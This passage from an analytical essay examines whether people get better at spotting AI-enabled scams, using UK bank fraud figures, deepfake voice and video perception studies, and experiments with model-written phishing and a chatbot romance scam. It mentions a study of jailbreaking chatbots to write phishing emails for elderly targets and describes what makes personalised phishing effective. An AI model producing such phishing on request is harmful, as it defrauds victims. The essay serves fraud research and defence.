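Even if victims reported every dollar, the total wouldn't reveal whether people were learning, because it is the product of three numbers:

losses = attempts × success rate × average loss

The success rate of scams should fall as people and institutions adapt. The average loss also depends partly on learning, since a victim who recognizes the scam after one payment loses less than one who makes ten. The number of attempts depends mostly on the scammers.

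The table gives an invented example with two possible outcomes.

| | Attempts | Success rate | Victims | Average loss | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 | $5,000 | $5 million |
| People improve, but AI makes attempts cheaper | 3,000,000 | 0.05% | 1,500 | $8,000 | $12 million |
| Nobody improves, but police close scam centres | 400,000 | 0.10% | 400 | $5,000 | $2 million |

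In the first case, people get better at recognizing scams, and each attempt is half as likely to succeed. Losses still more than double, because scammers make three times as many attempts and pick richer targets. The success rate would have had to fall by two-thirds to keep the number of victims steady. In the second case, police close the scam centres and losses fall by 60%, although the remaining scams work as well as ever. Someone who looked only at losses would wrongly conclude that people got worse at recognizing scams in the first case and better in the second.

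Average losses have probably risen in the United States as well. Reported losses grew by nearly 430% between 2020 and 2025, which the FTC attributes largely to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. Scammers may be finding richer victims, or getting more from each one, without fooling a larger share of the people they contact.

### UK losses by type of scam

British banks publish figures that allow part of this calculation. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, covers authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into sending a bank transfer. It divides this fraud into eight types, with comparable data from 2020. The losses below are in millions of pounds and include scams with and without AI.

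| Type of scam | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 109.4 | 171.7 | 114.1 | 107.8 | 158.1 | 221.5 |
| Romance | 17.8 | 30.9 | 31.3 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Purchase (goods that never arrive) | 51.1 | 64.1 | 67.0 | 85.9 | 98.7 | 118.1 |
| Advance fee | 22.2 | 32.1 | 32.2 | 31.3 | 35.3 | 58.4 |
| Impersonation of police or bank staff | 90.9 | 137.3 | 109.8 | 78.9 | 67.9 | 55.5 |
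| Other impersonation | 55.8 | 77.5 | 67.8 | 57.3 | 37.2 | 36.9 |
| Invoice (payment redirected to the criminal) | 68.8 | 56.7 | 49.5 | 50.3 | 43.1 | 41.3 |
| Impersonation of a chief executive | 4.8 | 12.7 | 13.4 | 11.6 | 11.9 | 5.6 |

In 2025, investment losses rose by 40% and romance losses by 23%, both to record levels. Combined losses to the two main kinds of impersonation scam, in which criminals pose as police or bank staff or as other organizations, fell by 12% and are now less than half of their 2021 level.

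UK Finance also publishes the number of cases, so one can work out the average loss. Investment cases rose by 26% in 2025 and the average loss by 11%, to about £14,900. The number of romance cases rose by 22%, while the average loss barely moved. Impersonation of police and bank staff changed the most. Between 2021 and 2025, cases fell by 80%, from 29,406 to 6,016, while the average loss nearly doubled, from about £4,700 to £9,200. Total losses fell by only 60%, so they understate how much rarer this scam has become. (The year 2021 was a peak during the pandemic, but even compared with 2020, cases are down by 72%.)

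UK losses from the impersonation of chief executives halved in 2025, but there were only 197 cases. A single loss as large as the $25 million Arup lost through a fake video call would exceed the UK total for any year in the table. In the United States, reported losses to business email compromise, a broader category, have stayed close to $3 billion a year since 2023, according to the FBI.

Losses from investment and romance scams would be slow to reflect learning even if it were happening now. Banks log a scam once they have confirmed it, and UK Finance notes that victims can take years to realize they have been scammed. Some of the record losses in 2025 therefore come from scams that began well before that year.

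### Why UK impersonation losses fell

UK Finance thinks customers have learned. It attributes the fall in police and bank impersonation to advertising, including its own Take Five to Stop Fraud campaign, and to the warnings customers see while making a payment. This is plausible because the lesson is simple. The scammer typically tells victims to move their money to a "safe account", and anyone who knows that banks don't ask for this can refuse, however convincing the voice is. But UK Finance is judging its own campaign, and it doesn't compare people who saw the advertisements with people who didn't.

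The American figures suggest that warnings alone were not enough. Reported US losses to government impersonation nearly doubled in 2025, from $406 million to $798 million, according to the FBI. Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025* (2026) reports that losses to impostors of all kinds have nearly tripled since 2020. Changes in reporting may explain some of the increase. But Americans have had plenty of official warnings too, so unless the British learn much faster than Americans, something besides public education probably helped them.

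Better controls are a plausible explanation. Before a transfer, British banks check whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the receiving account, a check called confirmation of payee. UK Finance says that this check and payment warnings can help when victims think they are paying someone else, such as their solicitor. They help much less with a fake investment, because the victim intends to pay the company that is cheating him.

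The losses fit this explanation well. Since 2021, losses have fallen in all four types of scam where the money goes to someone other than the person the victim meant to pay (invoice fraud and the three kinds of impersonation), and risen in all four where the victim pays the intended recipient. In October 2024, the UK began requiring banks to reimburse most victims, which gave banks another reason to stop payments, but most of the fall in impersonation losses came before that.

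Scammers moving to whatever still works would produce the same pattern. Between 2021 and 2025, losses to the four falling scams dropped by £145 million and losses to the four rising ones (investment, romance, purchase and advance fee scams) grew by £138 million, so the total hardly changed. The timing fits this explanation less well. Losses in both groups fell from 2021 to 2023, by £124 million in total, and the big rise in the second group came in the next two years. A move to other scams can't easily explain the early fall in impersonation losses, unless the criminals switched at once and their new victims took two years to discover the fraud.

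All three explanations are probably partly true. Controls and warnings probably mattered more at first, and the move to other scams mattered more after 2023. The clearest sign of adaptation in these loss figures is the 80% fall in the number of successful police and bank impersonations over four years. The success rate may have fallen by more or less than that, depending on how many attempts scammers made.

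### Counting the attempts

UK Finance counts a case only when someone has lost money, so its figures exclude customers who hang up on a fake bank employee and customers whose bank blocks the payment.

Banks keep better records of unauthorised fraud, in which the criminal makes the payment without the customer's agreement. UK Finance's figures for online, telephone and mobile banking include the value of fraud that banks prevented. Banks stopped 52% of what criminals tried to take in 2022 and 70% in 2025. The criminals' success rate by value therefore fell from 48% to 30%. UK Finance publishes no equivalent figures for APP fraud.

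A foreword to the same report by two fraud-detection companies, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, allows a rough estimate of how the success rate of scam attempts changed. BioCatch's data from nine UK financial institutions show 62% more scam attempts in 2025 than in 2024, while UK Finance's figures show a 7% rise in confirmed APP cases. Together, these numbers imply that the success rate fell by about a third in one year (1.07 ÷ 1.62 = 0.66).

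That would be very fast, but the calculation is weak. The two figures cover different sets of institutions, and the foreword doesn't explain how BioCatch recognizes an attempt. Better software could detect more attempts even if scammers made no more of them. BioCatch also works with banks, so its data probably exclude most of the people who ignored the first message. If the success rate did fall, the banks may have contributed more to the drop than their customers did.

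In a Gallup survey, 41% of US adults said they encountered an attempted scam at least once a day in 2025, which implies at least 40 billion attempts that year. With about 15 million victims, at most about one attempt in 2,600 succeeded. If Gallup asked the same questions every year, this ratio would give a crude trend. But respondents decided for themselves what counted as a scam attempt, and people who get better at spotting scams will report more of them, so the success rate would seem to fall faster than it does.

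None of these sources counts attempts by method, so they can't show how often cloned-voice calls or faked video meetings succeed. They also don't record whether the target ignored each attempt, recognized it as a scam, tried to pay but had the payment blocked, or lost the money. Phone companies and platforms can see many of the first contacts, and banks can see the payments. Tracking a scam from first contact to payment would require linking their records.

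## Do people get better at telling a cloned voice or a faked face from a real one?

Experiments can measure how often people recognize a cloned voice, which loss figures can't. Most of these experiments cover only a single year, but researchers ran the same online voice game in 2021 and again in 2026, and the second group of players did worse than the first.

### One listening game, five years apart

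Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021), in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, asked visitors to a website to listen to clips of English speech and say whether each was authentic or fake. Players could replay a clip as often as they liked. After each answer, the game showed them the truth and what a machine detector had answered. When it played a fake, it favoured the systems that had fooled earlier players, since some were too easy to be worth much testing. (Players caught one of them more than 99% of the time.)

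Müller and Choong (2026) repeated the game with newer fakes in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*. They collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people on 138 speech systems, up from 14,912 judgments from 472 people on 13 systems in 2021.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes judged fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Genuine clips judged genuine | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| All clips judged correctly | 72.8% | 68.7% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.21 | 0.92 |
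| Response criterion (c) | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech about as well as before, but have become more sceptical of all recordings. They don't report d′ or c, so the last two rows are calculated from their percentages, using the formulas from Anna's case.

The calculation supports only part of their conclusion. If players had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes, as the suspicious Anna did. The 2026 players accepted 64.1% of genuine clips. With the sensitivity of 2021, they should also have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71.2%. They leaned slightly towards "fake", and they were also worse at separating fakes from genuine speech. With the lower sensitivity and no lean, they would have accepted about 68% of the genuine clips. So about five of the 8.6 points lost on genuine speech come from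 lower sensitivity, and the rest from greater suspicion. This split is rough because the percentages pool players and speech systems that differ a lot.

Even the extra suspicion may not show that people trust real voices less in daily life. The game is designed to play a fake half the time, but the published percentages don't match that design. If the overall accuracy of 68.7% is a plain average over judgments, about 65% of the clips must have been fakes. Players who see the right answer every time could notice that "fake" is usually the better guess. To get the highest score with that mix, they should have leaned towards "fake" much more than they did.

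The genuine clips also changed, from a single research dataset in 2021 to three others in 2026. Some real recordings sound more artificial than others, so part of the drop may be due to the recordings and not the listeners. The 2026 players had also practised less, hearing an average of about 20 clips each, compared with 32 in 2021. This was partly because Müller and Choong kept anyone who had played five rounds, while the earlier study required ten.

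The largest planned change was in the fakes. Players caught 61.3% of the fakes from commercial voice services, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.65, and 65.9% of those from systems that build speech piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence. Scammers would probably use these two kinds because anyone can get them. Players caught 74.9% of the fakes from older kinds of system, with a d′ of about 1.03, which is still below the 2021 figure. Better fakes therefore explain some of the fall in sensitivity but probably not all of it.

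The machine detector in the 2026 game was right 94.5% of the time, and 83.7% of the time on the kind of fake it did worst on. Müller and Choong call this stable because the 2021 detector scored 95.5%. But Müller and colleagues had explained in 2021 that their high-scoring detector relied on silence in the clips, which in that dataset indicated whether a clip was genuine. Once they trimmed the silence, a more advanced detector did about as well as people. The 2026 detector may not use such a shortcut, though detectors often do worse on speech systems they were not trained on.

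Neither study provides much evidence about the older people targeted by grandparent scams. Players chose to take part, and in 2026 they were mostly young. The 2026 analysis by age covered only people from 18 to 49 and showed no meaningful trend, whereas in 2021 accuracy fell steadily with age. The game is anonymous, so some people may have played in both years.

### Recognizing a person

Cloned voices fool listeners more often about who is speaking than about whether the voice is AI-generated, and who is speaking is what a grandmother wonders when she answers the phone. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they recognized the AI voices only about 60% of the time. According to *The Voiceprint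 Fallacy* (2026), the test covered more than 200 speakers, and other experiments with cloned voices show that accents also affect these identity judgments.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that listeners consistently tended to call clones human. A few clones sounded more human than the people they copied. This tendency is the opposite of the scepticism that Müller and Choong describe, and it is more worrying for families because scammers who pose as relatives use clones of particular people.

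All of these tests used ordinary speech, but *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the openings of scam calls. Two American men and two commercial AI voices read scripts about bank fraud, unpaid tax, a lottery and a prize, both calmly and urgently. The 22 participants identified the source correctly only 37.5% of the time, and their d′, a measure of how well they could tell the human and AI voices apart, was about zero.

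The paper describes 37.5% as worse than guessing, which is misleading because participants could also answer "unsure", and the researchers counted that as a mistake. The sample is also very small. Still, the most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips.

Participants' explanations suggest that they misjudged many clips because they treated "um", pauses and small stumbles as proof of a real person, although the researchers had scripted the same stumbles for every voice. They also distrusted voices that sounded crisp or monotonous, including some human ones. Participants who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes identified 6.4 of the 16 clips correctly on average, compared with 6.0 for the whole group.

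People can refuse a scam without knowing whether a machine is speaking, so these results don't show that participants would have fallen for the calls.

### Faces and video

*You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) ran the test closest to a faked video call with an executive. In it, 24 people watched videos and judged whether the speaker was really the person named. They were right 80.8% of the time, which is high for this field, but they accepted more than a quarter of the fakes. Knowing a face well may not help much. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* used ChatGPT to make new pictures of celebrities and reports that people could not tell them from real photographs.

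The newest large experiment on video used everyday scenes, such as cooking or melting glaciers, and no impersonations. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed silent clips to 973 US adults in November 2025. Half were real, and half came from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, then recent video generators. Participants got 62.5% right, with a d′ of 0.66. On average, they had predicted about 62% beforehand, but they ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high against other people. Those who used AI tools more, or who rated their ability to recognize AI content highly, were more overconfident.

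Results vary a lot with how the fakes are made. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested 87 people on 36 silent clips. Viewers recognized as fake 79% of the clips in which AI animated a still picture, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 made from a written description. They judged only 48% of the real footage of natural scenery to be real. By contrast, *Is this real?* found that people told real videos from deepfakes fairly well, and better than an automated detector did.

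In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 participants videos of talking faces, with sound, from two established research collections, FakeAVCeleb and DFDC. On first viewing, participants got 63.3% right on FakeAVCeleb and 59.5% on DFDC.

If people everywhere were coming to distrust real recordings, the response criterion (c) should also be negative in other recent studies. The table compares those studies, with d′ and c again calculated from the average rates.

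| Study | Fakes judged fake | Genuine items judged fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech game, 2021 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Speech game, 2026 | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 57% | 36% | 0.53 | +0.09 |
| Hashmi and colleagues, FakeAVCeleb | 51.1% | 24.5% | 0.72 | +0.33 |
| Hashmi and colleagues, DFDC | 46.6% | 27.6% | 0.51 | +0.34 |

Only in the 2026 speech game did people lean towards answering "fake". Sarfraz and colleagues write that their viewers tended to assume AI, but their averages show that viewers said "AI" slightly less than half the time. Xue and colleagues report a response bias (c) of 0.02, which is practically neutral. Viewers of talking faces still tend to believe what they see. Each of these video studies covers a single period, so people may be more suspicious of video than they were a few years ago. But if people had generally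 stopped trusting genuine recordings, the studies would probably show a clearer lean towards "fake".

### What practice and lessons add

People improve slightly as they play the listening game. In 2026, players got 67.0% right in their first five rounds and 71.0% after more than fifteen. Accuracy levelled off after about 20 rounds, even though players still saw the right answer every time. Only 136 of the 1,768 players were left by round 50, so the later figures come from unusually keen people, who may have been better from the start.

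Practice seemed to help more in 2021. Among people who played at least 20 rounds, accuracy rose from 67% in the first ten to 80% in the next ten and then stayed there. This may be because the fakes came from only 13 systems and the game favoured the hard ones, so players soon heard the same system again, which seldom happened with 138 systems. If this is the reason, players in 2021 were mostly learning the quirks of a few systems, which would help little against a new one.

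It's also unclear how much of the 2026 improvement came from players getting better at hearing the difference. Müller and Choong don't report the learning curve separately for fake and genuine clips. If about 65% of the clips were fakes, players could have gained a point or two just by answering "fake" more often.

Other attempts to train listeners have done no better. Mai and colleagues tested 529 speakers of English or Mandarin in 2023. Sun and colleagues report that these listeners spotted about 73% of the fakes and that hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. Sun and colleagues also describe a short course for undergraduates on pitch, pauses and audible breaths. Afterwards the students gave fewer "unsure" answers and did better on clips that had puzzled them at first.

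*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured listeners' ability to tell real voices from cloned ones (d′) separately from their tendency to call voices fake. Thirty Mandarin speakers judged 297 sentences, listened for 12 minutes to stories labelled "human" or "AI", and then judged new sentences in the same voices. For the most realistic clones, d′ rose from 0.27 to 0.34, which could easily be chance. It rose more for cruder clones, from 0.51 to 0.76, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

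Yang and colleagues think listeners did become more willing to answer "AI". They suggest that listeners may have worked out from the training that two-thirds of the recordings were AI-generated. Players of the 2026 game could have learned something similar.

Yang and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The brain's responses to human and AI speech didn't differ measurably before the training, but afterwards they did, in some cases within a tenth of a second. So the brain may begin to register a difference before the listener can use it. Longer training might therefore work better than the 12 minutes given here, but the experiment didn't test that.

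Lessons on still pictures of faces work better, at least when they match the generator that made the fakes. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* trained 524 people and tested each on fakes from one of five generators. Some watched a short video about that generator's typical flaws, while others watched a longer one covering all five generators. Both groups also did practice questions. The table shows how accuracy changed for single pictures.

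| Generator | Specific lesson | General lesson |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 58.0% → 68.4% | 56.5% → 67.6% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.1% → 79.2% | 65.3% → 72.0% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 70.0% → 83.3% | 72.8% → 77.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 89.4% → 97.4% | 88.0% → 81.2% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 82.0% → 93.9% | 75.1% → 75.7% |

The general lesson did not help people who saw faces from GPT-5, and it made people who saw faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 worse at telling real from fake. As mentioned earlier, the lesson led them to mistake more real photographs for fakes. The 342 people who returned five months later had kept most of their gains.

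*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* reports smaller gains with the same side effect. Among its 184 participants, those who received a short training session scored 2.79 percentage points higher than those who didn't. They caught more synthetic faces but made more mistakes on real ones. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, describe the results of such training as mixed. They found that super-recognizers, people with exceptional skill at recognizing faces, were better than others at spotting synthetic ones, so some of the ability may not come from training.

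Two experiments on a wider range of images were more encouraging. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a 30-minute session with an expert raised US government analysts' accuracy by 9 percentage points, from 72%. The plausible range for that gain is about 3 to 15 points. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons, including written tips, a game and practice with feedback, on 1,200 Americans. The lessons improved people's ability to recognize fakes by up to 13 points without making them distrust real pictures, although general lessons can have that effect.

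It is probably easier to teach people to spot faked pictures than cloned voices because a viewer can take time to study a picture, zooming in on an earring or checking a reflection. Speech on a phone call goes by before the listener can examine it, and the listener also has to keep up a conversation.

For talking faces, the best recent evidence of learning comes from Hashmi and colleagues, who told participants after each judgment whether the video was real, then showed them all the videos again in a new order. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on FakeAVCeleb and from 59.5% to 68.2% on DFDC. Participants improved by catching more fakes, with no significant change in false alarms. The researchers caution that their error rates can't separate sensitivity from bias, but a rough estimate from the averages is that d′, a measure of sensitivity, rose from 0.72 to 0.95 on FakeAVCeleb and from 0.51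 to 0.96 on DFDC.

That result is weak evidence of learning, because the participants had already been given the answers and needed only to remember them. Even so, they corrected only about half of their earlier mistakes and got about a fifth of their earlier correct answers wrong. Asked afterwards how confident they were, they said about 77% on average, but they had been right about 65% of the time.

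### When the generator changes

Training people to spot fakes is only useful against scams if it still works on the next generation of fakes. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* shows how quickly the signs can change. Before the training experiment, its researchers looked for flaws in 100 pictures from each generator. Among pictures with earrings, more than half of those from the three older generators had mismatched pairs, while none from GPT-5 did. Odd teeth were fairly common in pictures from StyleGAN3 and GRAM-HD but absent from those made by the two newest generators. Pictures from the newest two had an overly perfect look that the older ones lacked.

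Someone who learned in 2021 to check teeth and earrings would find nothing wrong with a face from GPT-5. The advice in Geissler and colleagues' lessons to look for extra or merged fingers may also stop working, and the "um" that reassured people in the scam-call experiment is already useless as a sign of a real voice.

Faces from newer generators are sometimes easier to spot. Before any training, people recognized faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5 as fake more often than those from StyleGAN2, which is several years older. The newer faces have a polished look that is easy to notice. But developers can correct a flaw that everyone notices, and scammers can choose whichever generator works best.

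There is little direct evidence on whether the cues people learn help them spot other kinds of fakes. Geissler and colleagues took most of their teaching examples from one image generator, DALL-E 3, and included pictures from others in the test, so some of what people learned probably works across generators of the same period. The results from Hashmi and colleagues are less promising. All their participants made 80 judgments with feedback on videos from one collection, FakeAVCeleb, before starting on another, DFDC. They began DFDC at 59.5% accuracy, slightly below where they had begun FakeAVCeleb, so either little of their learning carried over or the DFDC videos were harder.

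None of these experiments tested people on a generator that came out after their lesson. Researchers could easily do this by inviting the same people back a year later, as the face study did after five months, and showing them whatever scammers were using by then. The five-month result shows that people remember a lesson, but not that it still helps them with newer generators.

### What a suspicion is worth

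About half of the items in most of these experiments are fake, whereas hardly any phone calls use a cloned voice. Suppose one call in 1,000 does, and a listener performs as well as the players of the listening game. The table shows the results for 100,000 calls, of which 100 are cloned. The last row assumes that the machine detector's 94.5% applies equally to cloned and genuine calls.

| Judge | Clones suspected (of 100) | Genuine calls suspected (of 99,900) | Share of suspected calls that are cloned |
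|---|---|---|---|
| Players in 2021 | 73 | 27,273 | 0.27% |
| Players in 2026 | 71 | 35,864 | 0.20% |
| Players in 2026, commercial fakes | 61 | 35,864 | 0.17% |
| Machine detector | 95 | 5,495 | 1.7% |

If one call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice, about one in 500 of the calls that a listener like the 2026 players suspects would be cloned. Even with the machine detector, 58 of every 59 flagged calls would be genuine. For half of the listener's suspicions to be right, she would have to catch as many clones as now while suspecting no more than one genuine call in 1,400. That would require a d′ (sensitivity) of about 3.7, four times that of the 2026 players.

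In practice nobody doubts a third of their phone calls. The players knew that many clips were fake, and people who aren't expecting a fake have a much higher threshold for suspecting one. With the same sensitivity, they would miss more clones. If the listener doubted just 1% of genuine calls, she would catch only about 8% of cloned ones, and even then, fewer than one in 100 of the calls she suspected would be cloned.

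A caller's request is far more informative than the sound of the voice. Suppose, again as an invented figure, that one in ten calls in which a relative urgently asks for money is cloned. The request alone then raises the chance of a clone from one in 1,000 to one in ten. If the voice also seems fake to a listener as accurate as the 2026 players, the chance rises to about 18%. If it seems genuine, the chance is still about 5%, which is high enough to justify hanging up and calling the relative back.

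## Do people recognize phishing and scam conversations written by language models?

For years, people learned to spot phishing emails by their bad grammar and generic greetings, such as "Dear customer". Skilled criminals could always avoid both, but many criminals weren't skilled, and anyone could check for odd English in a few seconds. That check is now nearly useless because language models write fluent English.

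A language model's fluency helps only criminals who couldn't already write well. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared model-written phishing emails with human-written ones among about 9,000 employees of an educational organization. The emails simulated an attack from a colleague's hijacked account. The model-written emails worked as well as the human-written ones, and in some cases better.

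### What still gives a fluent email away

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 working Americans to judge phishing emails that a language model had tailored to their jobs. Participants knew every email was fake. They rated how convincing each one was, said what they would do with it, and explained what made the best and worst emails more or less convincing. The table shows counts of their comments.

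| Subject of the comment | Made the email more convincing | Made it less convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Channel (email, where a call or chat message would be normal) | 4 | 58 |
| Requested action | 38 | 123 |
| Sender | 61 | 84 |
| Style | 152 | 174 |
| Urgency | 43 | 39 |
| Personal or workplace details | 220 | 109 |
| Reward or favour | 72 | 23 |

The two most consistent warning signs are the channel a message comes through and what it asks for, and neither depends much on how well the email is written. One participant would have looked for a shared document in Microsoft Teams instead of clicking on an emailed link. Another worked somewhere that never emails staff to ask them to update their accounts. A criminal who knew the company well might avoid these signs.

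Personal details usually made the emails more convincing, but they backfired when they were wrong, as when one email mentioned lesson plans to someone whose job doesn't involve any. Style counted slightly against the emails, because some people distrusted stock phrases such as "I hope this finds you well" or thought the text sounded "mechanical". Stock phrases could replace bad grammar as the popular warning sign, but plenty of genuine emails contain them, and criminals can delete them once people learn to look for them.

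The survey included no genuine messages, so these counts show what people noticed but not whether it would help them tell phishing from real email. The stated intentions are also hard to interpret, because participants knew the emails were fake. Even so, 32% said they would open the link when the model had only their workplace, and 43% said so when it also had their job and a coworker's name. They were probably imagining how they would react on an ordinary day.

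Among participants who would not have opened the link, the share who would have reported the email fell from 37% to 28% as the emails became more personal, while the share who would simply have deleted it rose from 14% to 20%. This matters for companies because an employee who deletes a phishing email without reporting it protects herself but doesn't warn her colleagues.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also found that, across 35 model-written emails, readers were less suspicious of those that seemed more personal (a correlation of −0.49) and of those with a more credible sender (−0.44).

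### Four kinds of email at a German university

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig as part of its regular phishing training, because a survey can't show what people do with their real inboxes. Each employee received one of four kinds of email. For the personalized ones, the researchers used only information about the recipient that they could find on the public web.

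| Kind of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, model-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalized automatically by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalized by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(The 10.0% is a share of the emails sent. As a share of delivered emails, like the other three figures, it would be 10.4%.)

The generic emails did about equally well whether a person or the model wrote them, so the model's fluency didn't appear to help here. But the human-written email asked people to reset a password, while the model-written one invited them to a staff survey, and if one pretext was more convincing, that could have hidden a small effect of the writing. The human-written email also came from the university's earlier training and was presumably in good German or English, so the result doesn't rule out that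 bad grammar puts some people off.

Personalization raised the click rate, though probably by less than the near tripling reported in the paper. Most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the researchers had found nothing online, and those employees clicked less. Among employees with some public information, 4.7% clicked on the human-written generic emails and 6.0% on the model-written ones. The click rate for automatically personalized emails was 1.7 to 2.1 times as high. Some of that increase may be due to the subject matter, because the personalized emails tended to be about things like conferences and collaborations, which may interest academics more than passwords do.

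The emails personalized by hand did best, but one researcher with phishing expertise wrote all of them. Only 99 were delivered, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%.

Automation makes up for its lower success rate by being cheap. The automated emails cost about $0.03 each, whereas the researcher needed nearly 12 hours to produce 100. At that pace, the researcher would have needed about 160 hours to match the automated emails' 330 clicks.

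Only 6.3% of the employees about whom the most information was public clicked on a personalized email, compared with 12.7% of those with the least and 12.1% of those in between. Czybik and colleagues found that the emails to well-documented people stuck less closely to the facts about them, which may have made them less convincing. Or prominent academics may get so many unsolicited invitations that they have learned to ignore them. This group also clicked slightly less on one of the two generic emails, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

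Real attacks may be more dangerous than these rates suggest, because a week before the first email, the university told employees that a phishing exercise was coming and asked them to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who got no such warning clicked more. The researchers also switched off the spam filter for their emails, but this probably made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails in a test.

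### Why volunteers clicked so much more often

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) got much higher click rates from 101 volunteers, recruited mostly through universities. An ordinary spam email, slightly cleaned up by the researchers, got clicks from 12% of recipients. Emails written by human experts and fully automated emails each got 54%, and automated emails that a person could correct before sending got 56%.

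Automated emails therefore worked about five times as well as they did in Braunschweig. The 54% comes from only 14 of 26 people, and the plausible range runs from 35% to 71%, but chance can't explain a gap that large. The main reason is probably that the volunteers had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails" and so expected unfamiliar messages about their research, whereas the Braunschweig employees expected phishing.

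The volunteers had also stated their university and field when they signed up. This made them easy to find online, and the automated profiles were accurate and detailed enough in 88% of cases. Heiding and colleagues also used stronger commercial models, while the Braunschweig team ran smaller ones on its own hardware.

Heiding and colleagues' conclusion that automated emails now match those of human experts is less certain. An error made the link display incorrectly in 11 of the 24 expert emails, yet 72% of the people who received those emails clicked. That leaves about 5 clicks for the 13 expert emails that displayed properly, or 38%, compared with 54% for all 24. With so few people, neither rate rules out a tie or a clear win for either side. In Braunschweig, the human expert did more than twice as well as the models. However, both teams used models released by early 2025, and newer ones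 may have caught up.

The volunteers gave explanations similar to those in the survey of American workers. About 40% of people who received automated emails and answered the follow-up questions said personal details made them trust the message, compared with about 20% for the expert emails and nobody for the spam. Those who were suspicious most often cited the sender. People trusted the presentation of automated and expert emails equally, so spelling and layout no longer distinguished the two.

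Heiding and colleagues also estimate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. This figure is mostly guesswork. Nobody has good data on how often a click leads to a loss, so they substituted the rate at which visitors to legitimate commercial websites become customers.

Older people resisted phishing better than their reputation suggests in a test that Reuters ran with Heiding in 2025. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 12 of 108 older volunteers, or 11%, clicked on at least one chatbot-written email. That share isn't directly comparable with the 10.0% from Braunschweig, because the older volunteers received up to three emails each. They clicked on 12 of the 268 emails, or 4.5%. For comparison, Reuters cites the security company Proofpoint, whose clients' employees fell for 5.8% of millions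 of test emails in 2024.

The older volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them careful. On the other hand, reporters had picked the nine emails they thought were most likely to work. The test included no human-written emails, so it can't show whether the chatbots made any difference.

Results also vary a lot between workplaces. Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, ran simulations in three organizations with nearly 37,000 participants. According to Czybik and colleagues, click rates exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and model-written emails sometimes did better than traditional ones. None of those emails was personalized. Click rates for generic model-written emails can thus range from under 4% to over 30%, which suggests that the workplace and the email's story matter more than who wrote it.

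### A week of friendly conversation

Unlike a phishing email, which has to work at once, a romance baiting scam can build trust over weeks. In the week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues described earlier, 46% of the volunteers agreed to install an app for a language model, compared with 18% for a human partner.

Of the 22 volunteers, 10 complied with the model and 4 with the human. How often chance would produce a gap this large depends on how many people complied with both. It would happen about 3% of the time if all four who complied with the human also complied with the model, and about 18% of the time if none of them did.

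The model also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, and some people may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were university employees who chatted as part of their job after six hours of training, so an experienced scammer might have done better. Installing a harmless app is also a much smaller step than investing one's savings.

The volunteers' ratings are firmer evidence that the model was enjoyable to talk to. Overall, volunteers trusted it more than the human, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, and most sent it well over half of their messages. One called the conversations "almost addictive". But the researchers asked everyone to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment can't show how many targets would keep replying to a model in a real scam, where many stop in the first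 few days.

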